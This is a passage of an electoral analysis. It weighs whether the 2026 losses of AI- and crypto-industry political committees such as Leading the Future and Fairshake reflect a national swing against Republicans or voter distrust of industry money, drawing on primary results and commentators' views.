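- The national swing: voters turned against Republicans, so both industries should lose wherever they backed Republicans in close general elections.
- Distrust of industry money: voters dislike any industry that tries to buy influence, so both networks should do badly in primaries too.

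| What happened | AI is different | National swing | Distrust of industry money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairshake lost three of four competitive general elections | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Leading the Future lost in South Carolina | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Most Republicans backed by Public First in close races also lost | Unclear | Expected | Expected |
| Leading the Future won most of its open primaries | Not expected | No prediction | Not expected |
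| Republicans who opposed data centres still voted Republican | Not expected | No prediction | No prediction |
| Voters in both parties' areas rejected data centres | Expected | No prediction | No prediction |

The national swing explains the general election best. It accounts for the losses of both networks and of the Republicans whom Public First supported. It also fits Bonica's finding that statewide candidates of the same party finished close together, as Brown and most of the Democrats lower on the ballot did in Ohio. If voters had punished Husted for his donors, Brown should have run well ahead of the other Democrats, unless the ads won Husted enough votes to offset those he lost over their funding.

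Primaries largely remove the swing, and the evidence from them that voters penalize AI money in particular is weak. Leading the Future was on the winning side in 10 of the 11 open or otherwise uncertain primaries examined above, and Fairshake in 9 of 14 close ones. White used a stricter test of closeness for Fairshake, so the two records don't prove that AI money did better, but they don't suggest that it did worse.

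White leans toward a general backlash against technology money. After Stratton's win in March, she was unsure whether voters were rejecting that money or the industry had just attacked strong candidates, and she thinks November brought a clearer answer. It's hard to agree, because the losses in competitive general elections were all Republican losses in a Democratic wave. Distrust may have added to them. More voters called corruption crucial than any other issue, and candidates who attacked big donors were raising a closely related concern. But distrust alone doesn't easily explain the primaries, where almost two-thirds of the crypto money in competitive races backed winners.

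Crypto also drew more public attention in 2026 than in 2024, mainly because of Trump's income from it. If public attention weakens an industry's political influence, as Culpepper argues, it should have weakened crypto's too, so the failure of crypto money in November doesn't refute the theory.

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Both can be right if AI added a little to complaints about jobs, bills and corruption that already favoured Democrats.

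Hashim expects the larger effect to be on lawmakers, which is closer to what Culpepper's theory predicts. He thinks members of Congress will fear the industry's committees less, and that a bill tougher than the Obernolte–Trahan draft will probably pass in early 2027. As of early December this was still a forecast, and any such bill would need the president's signature.

A close general election in which the AI industry backed the Democrat would have separated the swing from a dislike of AI money. If she had run well behind other Democrats on the same ballot, the money would be an obvious possible cause. Leading the Future supported 16 Democrats in 2026, but none in a competitive general election. Fairshake didn't provide such a test for crypto either, because it backed the Republican in all four of its competitive general elections.
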